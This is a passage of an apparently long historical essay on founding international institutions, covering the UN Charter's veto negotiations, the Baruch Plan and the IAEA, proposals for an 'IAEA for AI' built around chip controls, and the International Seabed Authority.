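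Permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, as the Soviet Union found on 10 July 1946. The Security Council was about to consider the first report of the United Nations' Atomic Energy Commission, and Canada, which had no seat at the time, asked to take part. Nine members voted for the request, one abstained and the Soviet Union voted against. The Soviet representative argued that the matter was not procedural, which would have made his country's vote a veto. The president declared the motion carried and invited the Canadian representative to the table, according to the United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the council's voting practice. Members continued to disagree about which matters were procedural. In September 1950 the council invited the People's Republic of China to a debate on Taiwan with seven votes, the minimum required, over the opposition of two permanent members.

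Stalin accepted the formula at Yalta and cut his demand for extra seats from sixteen to two. According to the conference's protocol, in The National Archives' *Yalta Conference*, Britain and the United States promised to support Ukraine and White Russia (now Belarus) as original members. These seats and its own would give the Soviet Union three votes in the assembly. Roosevelt wrote to Stalin on 10 February that he would keep the promise but worried about what Americans would say when they noticed that their country had one vote.

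Clause 4 had promised an organisation open to all "peace-loving" states, and the three leaders also decided in practice which states qualified. They invited the members of the wartime alliance, along with nine other countries on condition that they declared war on the common enemy by 1 March 1945. Later applicants would need a recommendation from the Security Council, which any of the five permanent members could veto if it did not consider the applicant peace-loving.

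### San Francisco

Delegates began work on the Charter in San Francisco on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after Roosevelt's death. The four governments that had signed in Moscow sponsored the conference. According to an American record published by the Office of the Historian, they came with an understanding that they would keep the Dumbarton Oaks Proposals and the Yalta formula "in principle". The other governments had played no part in writing either one, and many disliked them. Canada and Australia had already told London that no great power should have a veto in its own disputes. The Polish government in exile feared that the new body would have too much authority, whereas the League had had too little.

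The smaller states widened the organisation's work. Under the Dumbarton Oaks text, the assembly could discuss questions of peace and security and promote economic and social cooperation. Australia led a campaign for a broader right, and the Charter lets the assembly discuss anything within the Charter's scope. The assembly still may not make recommendations on a dispute while the Security Council is dealing with it, unless the Security Council asks. The Economic and Social Council and a new Trusteeship Council for colonial territories became principal organs. Canada secured a rule that a state outside the Security Council may take part in decisions on the use of its own troops. Latin American governments wanted to defend one another without waiting for the Security Council's permission, and the Charter recognises a right of collective self-defence until the Security Council has acted.

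The three powers agreed on a veto formula at Yalta in February 1945, but in June they still disagreed about what it meant. On 17 May New Zealand's delegates said that the formula was far from clear and asked the sponsors exactly which decisions it covered. Only the British answered. Alexander Cadogan gave his personal opinion that a permanent member could not block an inquiry into a dispute, according to *Forde and Evatt to Chifley*, a cable from the Australian delegation (Forde and Evatt, 1945). Two weeks later the Soviet ambassador said his government believed the veto applied even to discussing a dispute.

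Stalin dropped the claim within days, after Truman's envoy Harry Hopkins raised it with him in Moscow. The sponsors then said in a joint statement that no single member could stop the council from discussing a dispute, but that a permanent member could veto an investigation, because it might start a chain of events ending in the use of force. On investigations, the smaller states got less than Cadogan had offered them. Australia also tried to remove the veto from peaceful settlement altogether, but failed. The conference was able to adopt the voting article because many Latin American delegations abstained. In a later General Assembly debate, their representatives resented the suggestion that they had abstained under "pressure", according to a New Zealand report held by the National Library of New Zealand.

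The conference adopted Article 27, which repeats the Yalta formula with new cross-references and "shall" in place of "should". The five permanent members also kept a veto over amendments to the Charter, so the smaller states could not easily reopen the matter. Still, the smaller states had gained something compared with the League, where every member of the council had a veto.

Delegates of fifty governments signed the Charter on 26 June 1945. Poland, which had no government that all the sponsors recognised, signed later. Truman took the Charter to the Senate in person on 2 July, and senators approved it on 28 July by 89 votes to 2, as *How was the United Nations formed after World War Two* recounts. After 29 states had ratified it, the Charter came into force on 24 October, just under two years after the Four Nations Declaration was signed in Moscow.

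The Senate's vote followed a long campaign. Haynes and Ignatieff, in *Mobilizing Public Support for the United Nations*, describe how the State Department distributed 2.1 million publications through more than four hundred citizens' groups. John Dickey, who ran the department's new public affairs office, explained the timing in an October 1944 memo. He wrote that people should argue about the details before the final conference, because afterwards the question had to be "Are you for or against this treaty now?" The department had reason to work through private groups, since isolationist senators would have objected to a direct campaign. One of them, Robert Reynolds, chaired the Senate's Military Affairs Committee.

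### Did the United States write the Charter?

Historians and officials sometimes describe the Charter as almost entirely American. Haynes and Ignatieff come close to this view, writing that the Dumbarton Oaks Proposals contained all the essential provisions of the earlier American draft. Ehrhardt adds that the Charter's basic structure remained "virtually the same" as that of the proposals. Welles's protocol of August 1943 already had the council of eleven and the great-power veto, and the voting formula was Roosevelt's.

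The claim is weaker than this suggests. American and British planners had been talking to each other for years, and Ehrhardt says this is partly why their plans were similar, so it is hard to tell who thought of what. The secretary-general's right to bring a matter before the Security Council came from a British recommendation. The rule that a party to a dispute must abstain began as the British position, and the Americans adopted it during the talks. The veto over enforcement, which has mattered more than any other provision, is in the Charter because the Soviet Union insisted on it, although the Americans also wanted a veto and could hardly have won the Senate's approval without one.

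At San Francisco the twelve chapters of the proposals became nineteen, with the additions on self-defence, colonial territories and the assembly. American officials helped to draft many of these additions, but often in response to others' demands. It is fair to say that the United States designed the institution and led the drafting for most of the process. But it could not decide alone what the great powers could veto, and it accepted much text that its planners had not asked for.

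### Food, relief, money and aviation

Governments were already founding narrower organisations while the general one was only a clause in the declaration, and work on the earliest had begun before the declaration. Allied education ministers had been meeting in London since October 1942 and drafted the plans from which UNESCO, the United Nations' education and science agency, grew. According to the United Nations, delegates to a conference on food and agriculture met at Hot Springs, Virginia, from 18 May to 3 June 1943 and set up a commission to write a constitution for a permanent body. Governments signed that constitution on 16 October 1945, eight days before the Charter came into force.

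Work on relief moved faster because people were starving. On 9 November 1943, ten days after the signing in Moscow, 44 governments agreed to create the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration, which fed and housed people in liberated countries. The same four powers made up its central committee. Delegates of 44 states met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, from 1 to 22 July 1944 and agreed to create the International Monetary Fund, which began operations in December 1945, according to World History Encyclopedia's *How the United Nations was Born from WWII*. A conference in Chicago produced an aviation convention in December 1944, and a provisional organisation worked under it from 1945 until enough states had ratified the convention in 1947.

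These governments took a different route from clause 4. They picked an urgent job, founded a body to do it and left its place in the larger scheme for later. The Dumbarton Oaks Proposals provided for bringing such bodies "into relationship" with the new organisation by agreement. Pasvolsky had complained in 1943 that separate talks were confusing the American public, but the talks also gave officials from dozens of countries practice in running things together.

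Another advantage of the narrow route was that it could survive a great power's absence. The Soviet Union sent a delegation to Bretton Woods but never joined the fund, and it stayed away from the Chicago conference, yet both institutions went ahead. A security council without the Soviet Union, however, would probably have been an alliance against it.

Congress was more divided over these bodies than over the principle. Voteview's *78th Congress > Senate > Vote 164* records a Senate vote of 47 to 9 for American participation in the relief agency on 21 March 1944, and Voteview's *78th Congress > House > Vote 113* records a House vote of 287 to 57 a day later. About 84% and 83% of those voting were in favor, compared with 94% for the Connally resolution and 93% for Fulbright's. Relief, unlike the resolutions, cost money. Still, the later vote on the Charter was more lopsided than any of these,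 so senators did not simply become more reluctant as the commitments became more concrete.

### What the declaration caused

Several early accounts give the declaration a large role. The American Historical Association's *Building a Workable Peace* (1946), a discussion pamphlet for American soldiers, called it the "first official step" towards the organisation and noted how quickly the Senate echoed its language. The United Nations' own history describes the national drafting committees as a result of the declaration. The Dumbarton Oaks Proposals also based the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all peace-loving states", a phrase from clause 4. On this view, the declaration bound the four governments to continue when the talks on voting nearly collapsed in September 1944, because each had told its public and its allies that an organisation was necessary and could not abandon the talks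 without breaking its word.

Much of the evidence fits equally well with the opposite view, that American planning and an Allied victory would have produced the organisation without the declaration. The House had voted for international machinery five weeks before the declaration. Connally also had a draft resolution ready and had it cabled to Hull in Moscow, so Washington was influencing the conference as well as being influenced by it. When he added clause 4 to his text, he told the Senate that it changed nothing and only restated what the resolution already contained. He had a motive to say so, since he was defending his draft against colleagues who had called it vague. But the State Department had been planning for nearly four years by then and did not intend to stop.

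Stalin's conduct suggests that the declaration did not bind its signatories to a single international organisation. About a month after his government had agreed to one in clause 4, he suggested to Roosevelt at the Tehran conference that there should be two, one for Europe and one for the Far East. Roosevelt replied that the American public would not join two, and Stalin eventually accepted a single organisation. The prospect of losing American participation seems to have persuaded him.

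Victory and planning do not fully explain the outcome either, since the Allies had also won in 1918 and an American president had led the planning for the League, yet the United States never joined it. The main difference in 1945 was political work within the United States. Roosevelt's officials briefed congressional leaders in private, the Republican Party endorsed an international organisation in September 1943, and senators voted for the principle twenty months before they saw the treaty. The declaration helped Connally present the organisation as something that Britain, the Soviet Union and China had already accepted, and it included the word "organization", which his critics had been asking for. A resolution would very likely have passed without the declaration, though perhaps later and in vaguer terms.

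So the United Nations would probably have been created without the declaration. The declaration may have saved some months, since Soviet officials drew up their first substantive plan only after it, and each government had a reason to have a draft ready when the others did. It did almost nothing to settle the voting rules, which the governments took another sixteen months to agree on and then quarrelled over how to interpret.

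The declaration's effect is clearest in China's permanent seat on the Security Council. The Soviet and British governments had doubts about China, but they agreed to give it the seat, with the same veto as their own. American officials had wanted this since before the Moscow conference and would have pressed for it in any case. But once Molotov and Foo had both signed a document about who would organise the peace, it was much harder to argue that China did not belong on the council.

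## Atomic energy, 1945 to 1957: one plan refused and a weaker agency founded

On 16 July 1945, twenty days after delegates signed the United Nations Charter, American scientists tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico. The United Nations therefore began without any body or voting rule designed for atomic weapons, which soon dominated its work on disarmament.

A few people had wanted to start earlier. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) begins its account of the proposals with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who in 1944 urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on controlling it. That September two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years. But the project stayed secret, so the diplomats who drafted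 the Charter could not plan for the bomb.

### A second agreement in principle

On 15 November 1945, Truman, British prime minister Clement Attlee and Canadian prime minister Mackenzie King issued a joint declaration in Washington calling for a United Nations commission on atomic energy "at the earliest practicable date", a phrase also used in clause 4 of the Four Nations Declaration. The 1945 text is more specific than clause 4 (Truman Library, 1945). The commission would make proposals for exchanging basic science, limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses, removing atomic weapons from national arsenals, and using inspection and other safeguards to protect states that complied. It would work in stages, and success at each stage would create the confidence needed for the next.

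The three leaders also offered to share basic science with any country that would do the same. But they would not share industrial methods until enforceable safeguards existed, because much the same methods could be used to make bombs.

The Soviet Union had no part in this text. In December James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, took the proposal to Moscow, where he met Molotov and other veterans of the 1943 conference. Pasvolsky, who had explained the case for the 1943 declaration to Hull, had helped draft the American paper. His version would have let the commission start one stage before finishing the previous one, but the ministers kept the stricter wording from November. On 23 December Byrnes accepted a Soviet request that the commission report to the Security Council, according to the State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945).

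Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, describes the result as an exchange in which the Soviet government accepted stages mainly because the Western governments accepted the tie to the Security Council. The Americans had made sure they would not have to give up their advantage all at once, and the Soviets had made sure they could use their veto. The American and Soviet governments argued about these two points for the next three years.

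On 24 January 1946, only ten weeks after the declaration in Washington, the General Assembly adopted the ministers' text without a dissenting vote, creating the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Its members were the eleven states on the Security Council and Canada. However, the commission could only make recommendations.

### What the Americans proposed

Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, to prepare the American position. The committee passed the technical questions to a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, sat on the board. The government published the resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report in March 1946.

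The consultants did not believe that inspection alone could work, since a government could switch a lawful plant to making weapons. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and carry out every dangerous activity itself, from mining to refining. Countries could still run power stations on fuel that the authority had "denatured", or treated so that nobody could use it in a bomb. (Denaturing later proved technically impossible.) The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would hold them all if the scheme collapsed.

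The plan would mainly have given other states warning. The consultants estimated that a government that seized one of the authority's plants would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. Other states could use that year to go to war with conventional weapons. The consultants left out enforcement because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to a history published by the US Department of Energy's technical information office (OSTI).

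Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American case. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, and the plan he presented on 14 June 1946 differed from theirs. States that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States had wanted a veto a year earlier, but Baruch thought the bomb had changed the situation. He estimated the warning time at three months to a year, too short for a long debate in the council.

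Acheson and Lilienthal opposed the penalties as unworkable. When Baruch consulted the military chiefs, General Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz doubted that sanctions would work or that other states would accept them.

Historians disagree about how much else Baruch changed. The Department of Energy history mentions only one major change, on enforcement. Zaidi and Dafoe add that he left more of the mining and refining to private companies and insisted that a survey of Soviet resources come first. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would give up little in the early stages and could abandon the process partway through. Wu shows that the order came partly from the consultants, who had already put a survey of raw materials first because the authority could not take over deposits before it knew where they were. Acheson's committee had then made them add a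 section on stages, which they did unhappily. Baruch kept this order and added penalties that no veto could stop, so the Soviet Union had more to fear from entering the process.

### The Soviet answer and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a different plan that kept the veto. States would first sign a convention banning the making and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing bombs within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. Two committees would then work on exchanging scientific information and on ways to check compliance.

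The commission asked a group of scientists whether control was possible. In October 1946 they reported finding no technical reason to think it was impossible, but they declined to consider whether it was politically possible. On 31 December the commission sent the Security Council a report based largely on the American proposals. Ten members had approved it, and the Soviet Union and Poland had abstained. The abstentions could not stop the report in the commission, but the Soviet Union could veto any action on it in the council.

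The Security Council sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947. The commission produced two more reports, and in the last, in May 1948, it admitted that the talks had reached an impasse. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving all three reports. The General Assembly backed the majority's plan in a non-binding vote of 40 to 6, and suspended the talks in November 1949, less than three months after the first Soviet bomb test. The commission was formally wound up in 1952, as Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) recounts.

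### Who would go first?

Both governments said atomic weapons should disappear from national arsenals, but they could not agree who should disclose, admit inspectors or disarm first. This is known as the sequencing problem. When an agreement requires each side to give something up, the side that moves first is exposed if the other does not follow.

| Question | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
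| First step | A survey of raw materials in every country | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| Inspection | Free access for the authority's staff before any bombs go | Periodic visits to declared plants, after the ban |
| End of bomb production | At a stage left for negotiation | When the ban takes effect |
| Existing bombs | Disposal once safeguards protect everyone | Destruction within three months |
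| Position if the process stops halfway | The United States has its bombs and a survey of Soviet uranium | The United States has no bombs, and the Soviet Union has admitted no inspectors |

Under the sequence the United States proposed, foreign surveyors would have entered the Soviet Union and mapped its uranium while the United States went on making bombs. If the United States had then withdrawn, it would have kept its weapons and learned more about where to aim them. The authority would next have taken over mines and plants, and the United States would have disarmed at a later stage, though American officials never said when. Acheson's letter introducing the report left open how long the United States would go on making bombs, and the commission's majority said only that weapons should be eliminated once the safeguards gave every state security. The Soviet delegates asked what assurance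 they had that this stage would ever come.

The Soviet sequence would have left the Americans exposed instead. They would have had to destroy their bombs within three months and then wait for a second agreement on inspection, which even the Soviet side conceded nobody could guarantee. The American army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Without bombs or inspectors, the United States would have had weaker ground forces and no way to tell whether the Soviets were building bombs. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm.

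The two sides also risked different kinds of loss, because a government can replace a destroyed bomb if it still has the fuel and the engineers, but it cannot take back what foreign surveyors have learned. When the Soviet Union proposed an amendment in 1947 calling simply for the destruction of all atomic weapons, the Americans replied that the nuclear fuel was the real danger and that the commission should first settle who would control it. The Soviet delegate refused to discuss control separately from destruction, and the commission could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

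Smaller steps might have reduced the risk, such as the United States dismantling a few bombs for each region the Soviet Union opened to surveyors. But the United States had fewer than 20 bombs as late as 1947 and kept the number secret, so even a small exchange would have given away something important.

### Why the talks failed

One explanation for the plan's failure is that Baruch attacked the veto. The diplomatic historian Bernhard Bechhoefer, whom Wu cites, thought this let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", by defending the Charter and avoiding the subject of inspection. The attack gained the United States little, because the only punishment that could stop a determined great power was war, and states did not need the Security Council's permission to defend themselves. Baruch's own delegation suggested widening the definition of "armed attack" so that states could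 act in self-defence against early preparations for an atomic strike.

There was also a missed opportunity in 1947, when the Soviet Union proposed that the control body could take some inspection decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu faults Baruch for not exploring the offer, but Baruch had resigned after the December 1946 vote, so his successors were at least partly responsible. The Soviet government may have considered very few cases appropriate, but nobody found out.

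Wu's broader criticism is that the Americans designed a technically workable plan but hardly considered whether the Soviet Union could accept it. They expected the Soviets to admit foreign officials with wide powers soon after a devastating invasion. Wu reports an argument that Stalin might have accepted inspectors if the Americans had recognized his sphere of influence in eastern Europe. That is possible, but it is hard to imagine Congress approving the exchange.

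The Carnegie Endowment (2005) emphasises Stalin's own bomb, saying he was close to having one and would not accept a plan that limited Soviet sovereignty. "Close" is an overstatement, since the first Soviet test came more than two and a half years after the December vote, but the explanation requires only that he expected to succeed. Direct evidence of his thinking is limited. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes papers from his files, but most of them concern the last three months of 1946, after both governments had taken their positions.

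Zaidi and Dafoe judge that several causes were each enough to make the plan fail. In their view, the American government had given up hope by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda purposes, while the Soviet Union wanted propaganda and information about the American programme. If they are right, a better order of steps would not have saved the plan. The dispute over the order of steps still mattered, because it let both governments keep supporting disarmament in principle while refusing every practical way of starting it.

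In the 1946 talks on atomic energy, the United States was ahead and made the offer, and the Soviet Union refused it. This complicates the usual argument for acting early, which is that a country that knows it is ahead will refuse equal terms. The American terms were not equal, since they kept the United States ahead until the final stage, and the Soviet Union expected to catch up by itself. A country that is behind also has a reason to wait if it expects to catch up soon.

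### A smaller bargain

The next attempt came on 8 December 1953, when Eisenhower, by then president, proposed to the General Assembly that the governments with nuclear programmes each give some uranium and fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, to a new international agency. The agency would make these materials available for medicine, farming and electricity. He expected the first contributions to be small, and he pointed out that the scheme could start without the suspicion that any plan for worldwide inspection would arouse.

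This avoided the sequencing problem because no country had to disarm or open its territory first. The Soviet government initially demanded a promise not to use nuclear weapons, but it dropped the condition and joined the negotiations. The United States also had to change its Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which banned sharing industrial know-how until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Congress relaxed the ban in 1954. A conference in New York approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957.

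Under the statute, the agency must try to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. It must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance for military purposes. At first it could inspect only projects that it had helped or that governments had placed under its supervision. Its earliest safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Eisenhower's pool of fissile material stayed small because supplier countries preferred to deal directly with their customers.

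The agency's inspection duties grew after governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return they kept the right to civilian technology. The five states that had already tested weapons promised to negotiate on disarmament but accepted no deadline and no duty to admit inspectors. The treaty therefore settled the order of steps by requiring the unarmed states to act first.

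The inspectors still depended on what governments declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites it had never reported. In 1997 the agency's board approved an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. Half a century earlier, the Atomic Energy Commission had identified hidden plants as one of the most difficult political problems. If the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it reports this to the Security Council, where the veto applies.

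Signore Galilei calls the IAEA "much weaker" than the authority that Baruch proposed, and the agency did not stop the arms race. The two superpowers' combined stockpiles grew from more than 100 bombs in 1949 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Spreading civilian technology also had risks. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied. But governments could extend the existing agency's powers when they became willing to. By 2024 it had 178 member states.

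### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

In spring 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders, proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, soon supported the idea. Less than a year later the search for a single institution had faded, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The paper predicts several overlapping bodies instead, arguing that AI raises too many different problems, involves too many kinds of actors and divides the great powers too much for one institution.

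Belfield made the most detailed case for the comparison in September 2024. His International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. It would develop in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes test new frontier models.
2. The institutes share their results and methods.
3. Governments agree on common standards at international summits.
4. The agency checks whether companies keep their commitments, starting with whether they have published what they promised.
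5. Inspectors begin trial visits to data centres.

He would support the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT, under which only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips.

The comparison came up again on 16 September 2026, when Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat and one of eight candidates to succeed Guterres, called for the world to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. She told AFP that the United States and China had to agree on AI's future, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). She admitted that the paralysed Security Council was a problem but did not commit to changing which five states hold the veto.

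Guterres compared AI with nuclear energy, aviation and medicine when he addressed the Security Council on 24 November. He argued that people trust these technologies because governments held their makers to account. He asked for a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

These comparisons point to different institutions. The rules for nuclear weapons forbid most countries to have them but let five keep theirs, while the rules for nuclear energy encourage its use and require checks that nobody diverts material to weapons. A-Baki did not describe an agency, so her remark could support either approach or something closer to Baruch's plan. Belfield clearly means the energy approach, since the agency he proposes would promote frontier AI as well as monitor it.

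Critics object that governments agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree on the danger from AI. Belfield replies that the leading states already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing will provide more evidence. The history of the 1940s suggests that agreement on the danger is not enough. In January 1946 no government voted against the aim of eliminating atomic weapons, but in December the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the first step.

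Belfield's phases would avoid much of the sequencing problem, because governments would share test results long before anyone inspected a data centre. However, the leading state would never have to give up its lead, just as the nuclear powers kept their weapons in 1957. Such an agency might make ordinary development safer, but it would not end a race.

A pause would bring the sequencing problem back, because the first company or country to stop would have no assurance that its rivals would follow. Guterres warned in September that voluntary pauses will not work if they are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

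### What corresponds to fissile material?

The usual answer is the advanced chips that developers need to train frontier models. Chips are physical and expensive, inspectors can count them, and few companies make them. Belfield calculates that each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one to three. He compares a training run to enriching uranium, since both are long industrial processes that outsiders can monitor before the dangerous product exists. A government would struggle to hide a run on the scale he projects for 2030. If past trends continued, he estimated, the largest run that year could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people.

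The comparison works less well for trained models. Anyone who obtains a model file can copy it, whereas a thief who steals one kilogram of plutonium still has only one kilogram. Once a model has leaked, controlling the chips therefore does little more than limit how many copies can run at once.

Chips, unlike plutonium, also have no stable threshold for danger. The IAEA uses eight kilograms of plutonium as the approximate quantity from which a state could make a bomb, and that figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics. Nobody knows how many chips a dangerous model needs, and the number falls as developers find more efficient methods. Belfield accepts that his scheme would be much less useful if efficiency improved greatly or if developers found ways to spread training over many small sites.

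Lilienthal's consultants relied on distinguishing dangerous activities from safe ones, which was already hard for uranium. It is harder for AI, because companies use the same chips for ordinary business and for frontier training, and a model that helps a biologist design a vaccine may also help someone design a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies develop AI, while governments controlled early nuclear research. The authority proposed in 1946 would have taken over a few government plants and the mines that supplied them, whereas an AI authority would have to take over some of the world's largest companies, or at least their data centres.

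The biggest difference may be what an agency could offer. In the 1950s most countries had no civilian nuclear technology, so access to it was a good reason to accept inspectors. Today businesses and governments around the world already use AI, and many can buy it. Advanced chips are still scarce enough for access to be valuable, which is why Belfield makes them the reward for compliance. That reward would appeal most to countries that depend on imports. It would have little influence on the United States, which already restricts chip exports, and would stop influencing China if Chinese companies learned to make equally good chips.

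## The seabed authority, created before anyone could mine

Governments agreed on the principle behind the International Seabed Authority in 1970 and founded it in 1994. It regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction, where nobody has yet mined commercially. It is the clearest case of governments founding an institution before the activity it governs was commercially possible. The IAEA, by contrast, began work twelve years after the first atomic test.

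### Pardo's speech and the 1970 declaration

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, urged governments to consider international control of the deep seabed "before events take an irreversible course". Much of his speech concerned manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps of ore that cover about a fifth of the Pacific floor. By the estimates he quoted, they held enough nickel for 150,000 years at 1960 rates of use, compared with 100 years' worth on land. He feared countries with the right technology would divide the seabed among themselves and put missiles on it. According to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), he quoted an American congressman who called his proposal "premature" and thought new legal barriers would deter investment.

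Pardo called commercial mining of the ocean floor "imminent" and cited a calculation that a company could mine and process nodules for $28.50 a ton and recover metal worth $40 to $100. Governments had decades to negotiate only because such forecasts were wrong, and those planning an AI body cannot count on a similar delay.

Pardo wanted the General Assembly to declare the seabed the "common heritage of mankind", agree on principles, and then negotiate a treaty creating an organisation to manage it. This was much the same order as in 1943 to 1945. The industrial powers accepted the principle more readily than any immediate limit. In December 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union both voted against a resolution asking states not to exploit the seabed until an international regime existed. The resolution passed 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions.

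A year later, the UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970) by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions, according to the assembly's voting record. The United States voted in favour and the Soviet bloc abstained. Governments declared that no state could claim sovereignty over the deep seabed and that a future treaty would establish an international regime for it. They affirmed that this area existed but had not yet agreed where it began, describing its precise limits as "yet to be determined".

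### What the 1982 text required

Governments negotiated the treaty, the Convention on the Law of the Sea, from 1973 to 1982. Meanwhile, Western mining consortia surveyed the nodule fields, and in a 1978 test one of them lifted several hundred tonnes of nodules from the Pacific. It became clear which countries had the technology and which might lose income because they produced nickel, copper and cobalt on land. In a conference document published by the United Nations, one participant conceded that the technology was unevenly distributed and that "pragmatism has prevailed over idealism".

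The compromise, in Part XI of the convention, was a parallel system. Private and state companies would mine under contract with the authority, and so would the Enterprise, the authority's own mining company. Each applicant would have to propose two sites of equal estimated value, and the authority would keep one for the Enterprise or for developing countries.

A company would pay $500,000 to apply and $1 million a year from the start of its contract, long before it sold any metal. Once it was producing, it could choose between two ways to pay. The first was a charge of 5% of the metal's market value for ten years and 12% after that. On hypothetical sales of $500 million a year, the charge would be $25 million a year at first and $60 million later. The second was a lower charge plus a share of the company's profits, which rose to 70% of the most profitable portion.

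Companies also had to sell their mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if it could not buy equivalent technology on the open market. Governments would finance the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts.

Before the seabed mining industry had produced anything, negotiators wrote a cap on its output into the treaty to protect producers on land. The cap would last 25 years, starting five years before the first commercial mine opened. It equalled all the growth in world nickel demand over those first five years, plus 60% of the growth after that. If demand grew by 30,000 tonnes a year, the cap would start at 150,000 tonnes and reach 330,000 after ten more years.

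### Why the industrial states refused

In January 1982 Ronald Reagan, the US president, said the seabed terms would have to change before he could accept the treaty. He objected to provisions that would discourage mining, to the compulsory transfer of private technology, and to a decision-making role for the United States that did not match its interests and contributions. He also objected to the review conference planned for 15 years after mining began. If the conference could not reach consensus, three-quarters of the member states could eventually adopt and ratify amendments that would bind the rest, including the United States, without the US Senate's consent.

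The conference adopted the convention that April by 130 votes to 4, with the United States against. Britain and West Germany also declined to sign. France and Japan signed but did not ratify until the terms had changed. The United States had voted for the principle in 1970 but refused the terms once its companies had a stake, which fits the argument that agreement is easier while nobody knows who will lead. But the growing knowledge of who would gain is only part of the explanation, because the terms were also much more demanding than the principle, and a new administration more committed to free markets had taken office in Washington.

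Congress had already prepared an alternative in the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which let the American government license companies to mine until a treaty took effect for the United States. Congress wrote in the act that the country had voted for the common heritage principle in 1970 expecting a later treaty to define it. The 108 governments that voted for the principle had not agreed on what it required.

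### The terms that changed in 1994

By November 1993 sixty states had ratified the convention, enough to bring it into force a year later. Almost all were developing countries, which risked having an authority without the states that had most of the money and technology. Commercial mining also looked much further away than it had in the 1970s. Informal talks under the UN secretary-general had begun in 1990, and on 28 July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement that was officially about implementing Part XI but overrode it wherever the two conflicted.

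| Subject | 1982 text | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | $500,000 to apply, $1 million a year, and charges fixed in the treaty | $250,000 to apply for one phase, no annual fee before production, and later charges comparable to those for mining on land |
| Technology | Compulsory sale to the Enterprise in some cases | The Enterprise buys on the open market or obtains technology through joint ventures |
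| The Enterprise | Governments finance its first mine | No duty to finance it, and it starts through joint ventures |
| Production | Ceiling tied to nickel demand | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies |
| Council votes | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | If consensus fails, two-thirds on matters of substance, unless a majority of one interest group objects |
| Later amendments | Review conference could bind states that objected | No such review conference |

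The new voting rule let the industrial states block decisions collectively, without giving any of them a veto like that of the Security Council's permanent members. The authority's council has 36 members, and four of its seats go to large consumers or importers of the metals. Three of those four can block a decision that the other 33 members support. The 1994 agreement also guaranteed the United States one of the four seats if it joined, by reserving a seat for the country that had the largest economy when the convention entered into force.

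These changes answered most of Reagan's objections. Germany, France, Japan, Britain and Russia all joined between 1994 and 1997. President Clinton's government signed the 1994 agreement and sent it to the Senate with the convention, but the full Senate has never voted on either, so the United States has not joined. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended approval in 2004 and 2007, but in 2012 enough senators declared their opposition to block the two-thirds majority needed for approval.

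### The mining code in 2026

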